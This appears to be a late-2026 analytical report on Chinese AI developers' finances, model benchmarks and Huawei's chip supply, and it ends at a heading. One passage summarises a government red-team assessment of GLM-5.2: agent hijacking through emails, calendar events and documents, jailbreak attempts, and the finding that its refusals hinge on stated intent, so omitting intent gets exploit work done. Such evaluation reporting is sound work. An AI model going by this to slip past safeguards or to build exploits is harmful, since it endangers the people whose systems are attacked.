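Before MiniMax listed, its investors held preferred shares, which they could convert into ordinary shares or, in some circumstances, require the company to buy back. Because MiniMax might have had to repay the investors, it recorded these shares as a debt, at their current value. As the company became more valuable, this debt grew, and the increase was recorded as a loss. If an investor paid $100 million for such shares and their value then tripled, the company would record a debt of $300 million and a loss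 of $200 million, although it hadn't paid out any money.

The table separates this effect from the rest of the loss, using MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| Million US dollars | All of 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 79.0 | 30.4 | 116.6 |
| Reported loss | 1,871.6 | 402.2 | 358.0 |
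| minus change in value of investors' shares | 1,589.9 | 253.9 | 31.0 |
| minus share awards to staff | 24.0 | 6.6 | 28.2 |
| minus cost of listing | 6.9 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Adjusted loss | 250.9 | 138.7 | 293.0 |

MiniMax's adjusted loss for 2025 is less than a seventh of its reported loss, but it somewhat understates what the business itself lost. Operating costs were about $400 million: $253 million for research and development, $59 million for serving customers, $52 million for selling and $37 million for administration. Revenue was $79 million, which left a shortfall of $321 million. The adjusted loss is lower mainly because it includes $40 million of other income, such as investment and currency gains, and leaves out share awards, which use no cash but are a real cost to the other shareholders.

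When MiniMax listed, the preferred shares became ordinary shares and the debt disappeared. The reported loss for the first half of 2026 was therefore 11% smaller than a year earlier, while the adjusted loss more than doubled. Research spending rose from $124 million to $297 million, so the smaller reported loss does not show that MiniMax was getting its costs under control.

The same correction reduces Z.ai's 2025 loss by a smaller amount, from 4.72 billion yuan to 3.18 billion. On the adjusted measure, the two companies' losses for the first half of 2026 are almost equal, at about $292 million for Z.ai and $293 million for MiniMax. MiniMax warns that other companies may define the measure differently, so the similarity is partly a coincidence.

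### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In July, CAISI published an assessment comparing the model with three American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The scores are roughly the percentage of tasks each model solved, except on ExploitBench and PortBench, which give partial credit.

| Area | Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
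| Cyber | ExploitBench | 21 | 57 | 38 | 41 | – |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39 | 66 | 48 | 71 | 32 |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 42 | 80 | 61 | 78 | 44 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 75 | 90 | 87 | 81 | 74 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 75 | 83 | 80 | 79 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 91 | 93 | 91 | 96 | 90 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 96 |
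| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 98 | 95 | 96 | 99 | 96 |

Overall, these results put GLM-5.2 level with American models released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, the gap is about four months. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but its lead over V4 Pro was small. On both software benchmarks, the difference is within the margin of error. The mathematics tests have become too easy to separate these models.

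Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed because the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test. A private test is better evidence here than a public one, but PortBench covers only one kind of programming.

CAISI also tried to hijack agents built on GLM-5.2 through emails, calendar events and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model. None worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. GLM-5.2 did much better than the DeepSeek models that CAISI tested in 2025, although the second test covered only one type of attack.

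GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added a known jailbreak. But it refused none of ten practical tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. Its refusals seem to depend more on stated bad intentions than on the work itself, so an attacker could leave the intentions out. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

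These tests measure only what someone can get by asking, so for an open-weight model they understate how easy misuse would be.

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training, which it greatly expanded in a month. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 completed over 50% more tasks than GLM-5.2 in a coding evaluation. That gain must come from the later training. But Z.ai designed both the training and the evaluation, and the result would overstate the gain if the two used similar tasks.

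Independent results were good but less dramatic. In August, GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index with about a quarter as many parameters, but Epoch AI estimated that it was still six to seven months behind the best American model.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, doubts that distillation was a major factor in GLM-5.3's success. Reinforcement learning needs tasks for the model to practise on, software to run them and algorithms to learn from the results. Lambert argues that a developer can't get these by copying another model's answers. He adds that Chinese developers may be buying many of the same tasks as American developers, from American data companies. His argument is convincing about the software and algorithms but weaker about the tasks, because Anthropic alleges that Z.ai used Claude to write and filter such material.

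Z.ai also told investors that its model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It dates the score to the first half of the year but doesn't name the model. If the score belongs to GLM-5.2, it is hard to reconcile with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was well behind weaker American models in cybersecurity. The score more likely belongs to GLM-5.3, in which case the date is wrong.

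### Share prices and benchmark scores

A listed developer has a financial reason to do well on public benchmarks. On 13 July, four weeks after releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai sold 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, raising HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion). At January's listing price of HK$116.20, the same shares would have raised HK$2.3 billion. If better scores raise the share price even slightly, they are worth a lot of money to the company.

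The share price is also volatile. CAISI puts Z.ai's market value at $7 billion when it listed and about $65 billion on 17 July. At the price investors had paid four days earlier, the company was worth about $94 billion. If both July figures are right, the shares lost almost a third of their value in those four days.

Profits don't seem to explain these movements. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was lower than analysts had expected and its loss was much larger, according to China Daily. Yet its shares rose 32% the day after the results came out, Yicai reports. A JP Morgan analyst pointed to growing demand and the 83% increase in Z.ai's prices since the start of the year. Investors were apparently betting on future sales, and their expectations depend on how good they think the models are.

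Benchmark scores are an easy way for investors to judge that. In its August results, Z.ai told them that the GLM series had risen from 32 to 60 on the Artificial Analysis index in about 11 months. That score went out of date in September, when Artificial Analysis revised the index.

Lambert accepts that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic does, but says that tuning for them is normal across the industry and that GLM-5.3's scores are real. He thinks the timing of releases matters more. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, so Z.ai can keep improving its scores while its American rivals are still testing. He also thinks GLM-5.3 is narrower than Claude Fable or GPT Sol. Z.ai's main models handle only text, which leaves more effort for coding and agentic work.

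Adding GLM-5.2 to the earlier comparison of V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini gives a rough test of whether Z.ai tunes its models unusually heavily for public benchmarks. If it does, GLM-5.2's score should drop more than the other two models' scores between CAISI's public and private software benchmarks.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Outside pressure on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
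| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 42 | Listed company |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 44 | No outside investors at release |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 | Private investors |

The three drops are almost the same, even though the developers faced very different investor pressure. This supports Lambert's view that a listing makes little difference. It doesn't show that the public scores are sound, because all three developers could be tuning their models to the public benchmarks to the same extent. One private benchmark is weak evidence, and GLM-5.2 came out before the July share sale showed how much a high share price was worth.

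Securities law doesn't make a listed company's benchmark scores a reliable guide to how good its models are. The company can get into serious trouble for giving investors false figures, but a score from a heavily tuned model is still a true score. Z.ai acknowledges in its results that "benchmark scores are reported by us". Investors who want to know how good the next GLM is should wait for tests on private tasks.

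### Tang Jie's warning

In January 2026, days after the listing, Z.ai's founder Tang Jie said publicly that the gap between Chinese and American models may be growing. Founders of newly listed companies usually have a strong incentive to say the opposite, so his remark deserves more weight than a boast would.

He may still have had other motives. Saying that the gap is growing strengthens the case for more chips and government support, and prepares investors for years of heavy research spending. The remark covered Chinese models in general, so it didn't make Z.ai look worse than its Chinese rivals. A company under American restrictions may also prefer not to look like a threat. None of these motives shows that he was wrong or insincere.

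Later evidence doesn't settle whether he was right, because CAISI's estimate of the lag fell during 2026 while Epoch AI's average for open-weight models rose slightly. Lambert also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models internally than Z.ai and Moonshot do, so the gap could be growing where outsiders can't measure it.

### How significant Z.ai and MiniMax are

Z.ai clearly meets the capability criterion. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out, and GLM-5.3 matched Kimi K3 two months later.

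Z.ai also has the money to continue. The cash it held in June and the proceeds of the July share sale could cover losses at the early-2026 rate for almost eight years, though it will certainly spend faster than that. DeepSeek has raised nearly six times as much this year. Access to chips limits Z.ai more than money does, because it depends on other companies for them.

Others can replace anything Z.ai controls. Its platform had more than 7.4 million business and developer users by the end of August, but they can move to another model fairly easily.

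Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before wider release and held back the weights until it had finished its safety checks. By the end of June, it and its partners had used GLM models to find 2,436 software vulnerabilities, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Z.ai lists these publicly, but for flaws that nobody has fixed yet, it publishes only a digital fingerprint of the report, so that it can later prove what it found without helping attackers now. Other developers could copy this way of reporting flaws, and outsiders can check it. The staged release is harder to judge, since its value depends on what the tests found and whether a bad result would have stopped Z.ai from publishing the weights.

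MiniMax is less significant on this evidence. It had $1.32 billion in cash and investments in June, enough for a little over two years at its current adjusted loss. It earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China, so it depends more than most Chinese developers on foreign customers, whose governments could stop them from buying.

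## Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can fund AI from their other businesses, whereas Z.ai and MiniMax depend on investors to cover their losses. Alibaba has online shopping and cloud computing, ByteDance has TikTok and its Chinese apps, Tencent has games and the messaging app WeChat, and Xiaomi has phones. These four attract less foreign attention than DeepSeek, but they may matter more over time if frontier models keep getting more expensive, because they can afford a few failures and already have the users for a successful model.

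So far the money hasn't given these companies a clear lead. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index, two points below Kimi K3 from the much smaller Moonshot, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

### Spending and chips

Alibaba's accounts are the most informative. Its capital spending between July and September 2026 was 50.5 billion yuan, 60% more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. DeepSeek raised about the same amount in its first funding round. Only part of Alibaba's spending benefits Qwen, because the company also rents computing capacity to other AI developers.

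Alibaba's businesses don't generate enough cash to pay for its capital spending. Alibaba (2026) reports 15.7 billion yuan of cash from operations in the quarter and, after investment, an outflow of 34.5 billion. It held 488 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments, before deducting any debts, enough to sustain that outflow for about three and a half years. According to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*, AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan, just over a third of the capital spending. Alibaba says it wants to return to a positive cash flow, but that will be hard while it pursues its plan for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032.

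Tencent's capital spending was about $1.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*. That was roughly 40% of what Alibaba spent in the same quarter. ByteDance is private and publishes no comparable accounts. Xiaomi's total would be a poor measure of its AI spending because the company also builds cars.

The best-known chip figure covers several companies together. By January 2026, Chinese firms including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, worth over $50 billion, according to DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026). China was then blocking the chips at the border. Beijing reportedly gave all three companies conditional approval to buy some, according to Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.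 Orders are poor evidence of how many chips a company has. They show how many it wants, and buyers who expect rationing may ask for more than they need.

| Company | Quarterly capital spending | Flagship model in late 2026 | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan (2026) | Qwen4-Max, closed | Most common base for other developers' models |
| Tencent | About 13 billion yuan (2025) | Hy4, weights promised | WeChat and its business tools |
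| ByteDance | Unpublished | Doubao models, mostly closed | Over 100 million daily Doubao users (December 2025) |
| Xiaomi | Not comparable | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, open-weight | 27% of open-model traffic on OpenRouter (January 2026) |

### How many developers build on Qwen

Developers who train an existing open-weight model further for their own purposes most often start with Qwen. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024. They counted 942 million Qwen downloads by March 2026, about twice as many as for Meta's Llama.

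Much of this demand is for small models. Six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters had about as many downloads that February as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Models of this size can run on a laptop, but they are far less capable than frontier models.

Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for certain small files that accompany a model, including requests that only ask for information about a file without fetching it, according to its *Models Download Stats*. It doesn't remove repeat requests from the same user, according to its *Hub documentation*. A software team whose automated tests download a Qwen model 50 times a day would add about 18,000 downloads a year, but a company that downloads Qwen once and uses it to serve a million customers would add only one.

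Alibaba's own figures are much higher. Fortune (2026) reports that in August Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months. The rate Lambert and Brand measured in February would give about 0.9 billion over the same length of time. Alibaba may be including other download sites and the kinds of model that Lambert and Brand leave out, such as image generators. Fortune compares the claim with Hugging Face's 2026 totals for Google (418 million) and Meta (227 million), but the comparison is unreliable because Alibaba's figure is its own count and the other two are Hugging Face's.

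Counts of models derived from Qwen also differ. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, while Hugging Face finds 151,448, according to CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. Different definitions of a derived model probably explain much of the gap. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts about 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base, but more than 200,000 repositories with a Qwen tag.

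Many derivatives also involve little new work. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026), for example, is a compressed copy of an Alibaba model. Lambert and Brand exclude common types of compressed copy and models with five or fewer downloads, but still attribute a jump in June 2024 mostly to spam.

These faults affect every developer's count, though they probably inflate the counts for small models most, and they are unlikely to explain all of Qwen's lead. Qwen also gained a steady 180 to 210 new derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face figures that Constellation Research quotes, so its growth doesn't depend only on excitement about new releases.

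### Open weights for one flagship

Alibaba built this following with its smaller models and usually kept the largest ones to itself. It started its Max line in January 2025 and for a year and a half offered those models only through its own services. By the spring of 2026 it was closing other models too. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes three closed releases within three days and a promise to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes".

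Qwen3.8-Max was the exception. Alibaba previewed it on 19 July, three days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and promised to publish the weights, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026). It published them within a week of the full launch on 2 August. Alibaba called the model second only to Claude Fable 5, but it came fifth on the Artificial Analysis index in August.

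The downloadable version can do less than the one Alibaba hosts. It handles only text, can't answer without reasoning first, and by default accepts about a quarter as much input, according to Qwen's model card. Under the licence, companies must seek a separate agreement if they earn more than $50 million a year from hosting the model or from coding assistants built on it.

The next flagship was closed again. On 11 November, Alibaba offered Qwen4-Max-Preview for two weeks to subscribers of its Token Plan, with no pay-per-use option, according to Mynavi News' *Alibaba、次世代AI「Qwen4-Max」をプレビュー公開* (2026). OhmyNews notes that Alibaba gave no parameter count, benchmark scores or plans for open weights.

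Alibaba ended most of that secrecy after five days. On 16 November it released the full Qwen4-Max with benchmark scores and a pay-per-use price, and disclosed that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 71 billion are active for each token, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). It still hasn't published the weights, though it has promised smaller open models from the same series.

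The most likely motive is commercial. A business that runs Qwen on its own computers pays Alibaba nothing, and Jordamøn links the closures to Alibaba's target of $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years. Safety may also have been a motive. Alibaba says it strengthened its safeguards amid concern about the cyber risks of open-weight models, according to Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026). But the Max line was closed long before Qwen4, so a new worry about cyberattacks can't explain the whole policy.

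### Testing a model without its weights

Anyone who can buy access to a closed model can still test it by asking it questions and marking the answers. This was awkward during the Qwen4-Max preview because the subscription is meant for interactive tools and has a monthly allowance. Since 16 November, a tester with enough money has been able to run a full set of benchmarks.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max beat Kimi K3 on one benchmark of office work, taking 64 steps per task instead of 14, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. Qwen won partly by working for longer, which matters to anyone paying for it. Testers can also try to jailbreak a closed model or hijack an agent built on it, and repeat the same questions every few weeks to see whether the developer has changed it.

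Some checks are no longer possible, however. CAISI runs open-weight models on its own servers, but to test Qwen4-Max it would have to send its private questions to Alibaba, which could then train on them. Testers can't be certain which model is answering. They also can't retrain Qwen4-Max to find out what it would do without its refusals, since Alibaba doesn't offer fine-tuning for it. (Criminals can't do this either, and Alibaba can block them or withdraw the model, so closing the weights makes the model harder to assess and easier to control.)

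Readers can also check results at no cost by comparing what rival developers report for the same models. For example, Alibaba and Moonshot have both published Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model | Moonshot's figure | Alibaba's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7 | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4 | 59.6 |
| Qwen4-Max | – | 48.5 |

The two companies' scores for Claude differ by almost seven points, enough to change which model comes first. Alibaba also reports that Qwen4-Max leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 0.2 points and Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Neither lead is meaningful if the set-up alone can move a score by seven points. On the same test, Alibaba's older Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.6 in its August model card and 69.3 in the November comparison, although an update in September may account for some of the gain.

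Alibaba's unflattering figures deserve more trust, because a company has little reason to invent a large deficit for its own model. On ProgramBench, another programming test, Alibaba reports 31.5 for Qwen4-Max and 65.0 for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Lin's 20 percent

The best-known forecast from inside Qwen is pessimistic. At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, someone asked Justin Lin, then Qwen's technical lead, how likely a Chinese company was to overtake the American leaders within three to five years. He answered "below 20 percent" and added that even 20 percent was very optimistic, Liu reports.

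The reason Lin gave was that American companies were putting huge amounts of compute into research for the next generation of models, while Chinese companies were stretched thin. He was well placed to know how much compute Alibaba could spare for research, but he could only guess at what American laboratories were doing internally.

Lin's estimate concerns overtaking, so Chinese developers could stay a few months behind for years without proving it wrong. Even a 10 or 15 percent chance of overtaking would be far too large for a government planning for AGI to ignore. Lin spoke before Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's two funding rounds, which are reasons to raise the figure somewhat, though tighter American chip controls would be a reason to lower it. In November the US government moved to close a major route by which companies such as Alibaba obtain advanced chips, according to cash.ch's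 *Chinesischer KI-Boom*.

### ByteDance

ByteDance is the hardest of the four to assess. It publishes no financial accounts, it keeps most of its best models closed, and nobody outside the company knows how many chips it has. Its place among the large H200 buyers suggests it is spending heavily, but doesn't show how much of that goes to training new models and how much to serving Doubao, its chatbot.

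ByteDance's research is more visible. In 2025, Interconnects compared Seed, its research arm, to Meta's main AI research laboratory because Seed publishes varied and widely read papers. ByteDance has also released a coding model, a model that operates graphical interfaces, and a large set of test questions. The papers and releases are good evidence that the company employs strong researchers but weak evidence about its flagship models, since a company can publish its side projects and keep its main work private.

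ByteDance's low profile in open-model rankings does not show that it is behind. Startups publish weights partly to attract developers, and ByteDance has less need to do so because it already has an app with more than 100 million daily users. It is reasonable to be fairly confident about ByteDance's resources but very unsure about its capability until testers cover its paid models as thoroughly as they cover DeepSeek's.

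### Tencent

Tencent long relied on other companies' models, and it put DeepSeek into its consumer products soon after R1 came out. Interconnects judged in 2025 that Tencent's own language models had unusually strict licences and mediocre performance.

Hy4, released in November 2026, is a more serious attempt. Tencent published the August preview under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and says it will release the final weights too, so it is becoming more open while Alibaba closes its flagship. OhmyNews reports that the rate of hallucination (made-up statements) fell from 15.76% in the preview to 5.45%. To show why this matters, it gives the example of an agent that needs 20 steps to finish a task. The agent succeeds in under 4% of attempts if each step fails 15% of the time (0.85²⁰), but in 36% if each step fails 5% of the time.

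The arithmetic is right, but it exaggerates the benefit because a hallucination doesn't always ruin a step, and a good agent notices and corrects some of its mistakes. Tencent's figures also compare Hy4 with its own preview, so they don't show whether Hy4 is more reliable than its rivals. Tencent concedes that Hy4 still trails in research-level mathematics and long coding tasks. Both are important for automating AI research, so these weaknesses make Tencent a less likely near-term candidate to build AGI.

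Tencent has hired to close the gap, and its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI. At the same Beijing meeting as Lin, Yao said that China had repeatedly shown it could catch up quickly, and that its harder problem was a shortage of people willing to take risks on new approaches. More chips would help with the obstacle Lin described, but perhaps not with this shortage.

### Xiaomi

Xiaomi is a newcomer that has risen quickly. In the summer of 2025 it had released only small models. By January 2026, according to Lambert and Brand, it accounted for 27% of the tokens processed by OpenRouter's ten most-used open models, second only to DeepSeek. In September, Xiaomi's own comparison ranked its MiMo-V2.6-Pro first among open-weight models.

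The lead was narrow and ended the following month, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is still informative that a phone maker took the lead. Hugging Face suggests that companies such as Xiaomi and Meituan began building their own models once others had published strong reasoning models that made it cheap to do so. If that is right, open releases let any rich technology company get close to the open-weight frontier in about a year. Reaching the overall frontier is harder, because nobody has published the methods behind the best closed models.

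### Applying the four criteria

Alibaba has the strongest case of the four for being considered significant. Its models are close enough to the frontier to meet the capability criterion, and it has more known resources than any of the start-ups. It also controls things that others need, because developers rent its computing capacity and Apple plans to use its models, along with Baidu's, for AI features on iPhones in China. Its influence on practice is less certain. If Alibaba keeps withholding its largest models and its rivals do the same, fewer models near the frontier will be impossible to withdraw once released, but outsiders will know less about them.

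ByteDance and Tencent qualify as significant because of their resources and distribution. Tencent also has stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot, so it could benefit from a Chinese breakthrough even if its own model, Hy4, has no part in it. Xiaomi qualifies only on capability, and one strong release doesn't show that it can keep pace with the leading developers.

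## Huawei and China's supply of computing power

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can afford more AI chips than they can get. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and the Chinese government discourages companies from buying the older ones that the controls allow. That leaves Huawei as the main supplier, so its chip output limits how large a model other Chinese developers can train and how many customers they can serve.

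In May 2026 Huawei expected about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero.

### From chip design to software

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. The current generation has two versions, suited to different parts of a chatbot's work. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic because the chip processes all the words at once. Writing the answer takes less arithmetic but far more data movement, because the chip must reread the model's parameters from memory for each new token. According to OhmyNews, the 950PR suits reading prompts. The 950DT's memory is two and a half times as fast, which suits writing answers and training models.

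Huawei can design these chips, but US rules stop it from using TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. It relies instead on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which has no access to the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced factories use. SMIC makes the 950PR with older equipment and gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does. Huawei aimed to produce about 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026, a number Tom's Hardware expected to fall short of demand. SMIC wants to increase its output of advanced wafers fivefold in two years, and Huawei is adding two factories of its own.

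An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The US added HBM to its export controls in December 2024 and now bars Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling it to China, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The Chinese company CXMT has begun making small quantities of an advanced type, HBM3E, The Information reports in *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. But no Chinese company could produce HBM in volume in late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Huawei designs its own HBM and doesn't disclose who makes it, so outsiders can't tell how much it can get. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 60% and blamed a shortage of components.

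Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the links between chips matter too. Networking is Huawei's strongest area, and the company has made networking equipment for decades. Its Atlas 950 supernode joins up to 8,192 chips into one system, and dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) reports that a larger cluster can connect 256,000.

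Huawei is weaker in software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, whose libraries Nvidia has refined for more than 15 years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, works on the same principles but has fast versions of fewer operations, so developers who move to Ascend may have to write the missing ones. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* reports that Huawei sends engineers to help large customers such as Baidu and Tencent. It also relays a Chinese developer's description of an earlier Ascend chip as "a road full of pitfalls".

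DeepSeek has tried to make it easier to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. In September 2026 it published Ascend versions of two of its main code libraries, which use the same commands as the Nvidia versions. Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that one of them reaches 99.8% of the 950DT's theoretical speed under some conditions. That figure is only for matrix multiplication, and a chip that is training a model also spends much of its time waiting for data from memory and from other chips.

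### How outsiders estimate compute

Outsiders estimate how much AI compute China has by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rated speed and by utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. They add imported chips, smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Chip supplies are easier to compare in one unit, usually Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. An H100 performs about 2 PFLOPS (2,000 trillion operations per second) on 8-bit numbers, and a 950PR performs 1 PFLOPS, so Huawei's target of 750,000 chips equals about 375,000 H100s. Figures for smuggled chips are usually available only in dollars. An indictment described in the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) cites an order for 27 H100 servers for a total of about $7.6 million, which is about $35,000 per chip if each server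 had the usual eight. The table uses that price to convert the three smuggling rows to H100s.

| Source of chips | Reported amount | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 950PR target for 2026 | 750,000 chips | 375,000 |
| Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, by January 2026 | Over 2 million chips | Over 2 million |
| Alleged diversion through Megaspeed | About $2 billion | 57,000 |
| Alleged diversion in the Super Micro case | At least $510 million | 15,000 |
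| Alleged diversion in the Californian case | Over $300 million | 9,000 |

These estimates are very rough. Huawei may miss its target, and it makes chips other than the 950PR. The H200 row shows orders, most of which Nvidia had not delivered. The smuggling rows cover different chips over several years and include only the schemes that investigators or journalists noticed, so total smuggling could be several times higher. In the Super Micro case, the accused allegedly set out dummy equipment to fool auditors, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Even so, going by the table, the H200 decision seems to matter far more than any one smuggling ring.

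Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) provides one of the best 2026 estimates of Huawei's global position in AI compute. Somala and Bye multiply chip numbers by performance and conclude that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Huawei's share of new AI compute must therefore be under 4%, and lower still when Google's and AMD's chips are included.

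China's share is larger than Huawei's because China also has other chipmakers, older Nvidia chips and rented capacity. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If China's other chipmakers together matched Huawei, which is only a guess, domestic production would be about 7% of the combined Chinese and Nvidia total. Adding enough rented capacity to make up a quarter of China's supply would raise China's share to about 10%. The real figure could easily be half or twice that, and this method mixes one year's production with capacity built up over several years.

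### The Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's Rubin

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a fair comparison must use the same precision. Huawei rates the 950DT at 1 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and 2 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, at 50 PFLOPS for inference (running a finished model) and 35 PFLOPS for dense work. It doesn't name the precision, but Nvidia quotes both figures for 4-bit numbers. Using the dense figure, Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit precision. Comparing Rubin's 50 PFLOPS with the 950DT's 8-bit figure would wrongly suggest that Rubin is 50 times as fast.

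| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin | Rubin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 4-bit numbers | 2 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS | 17.5 times |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 19.2–22 TB/s | About 5 times |

The gap in memory bandwidth is much smaller than the gap in computing speed. Generating answers depends mainly on bandwidth, so Huawei's chips compare better at serving models than at training them.

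Huawei compensates for slow chips by connecting more of them. A full Atlas 950 supernode with 8,192 chips would have about 16,400 PFLOPS at 4-bit precision, compared with about 2,500 for Nvidia's rack of 72 Rubin chips. The supernode would be over six times as powerful, but it would use 114 times as many chips, all of which need electricity and cooling.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. At their rated speed, they would do as much arithmetic as about 9,100 Nvidia Rubins. If the Ascend cluster ran at 25% of its rated speed and the Rubins at 40%, it would match only 5,700. Judging by memory bandwidth, it would match around 30,000 Rubins when generating answers. Anyone who reports a single figure for such a cluster should therefore specify the task.

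That is still a lot of compute. At 30% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, the cluster could in principle repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in 19 hours. But DeepSeek intends to use the site for operating its models, and the estimate is based on adding up the speeds of 160,000 chips, which understates how hard it is to run them as one machine.

Huawei has brought forward its next chip, the 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027. Huawei promises double the performance, and ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s. With those specifications, Nvidia's Rubin would be about nine times as fast at arithmetic and twice as fast at reading memory. It is unclear whether Huawei can get enough of the memory the 960DT needs.

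### The controls in late 2026

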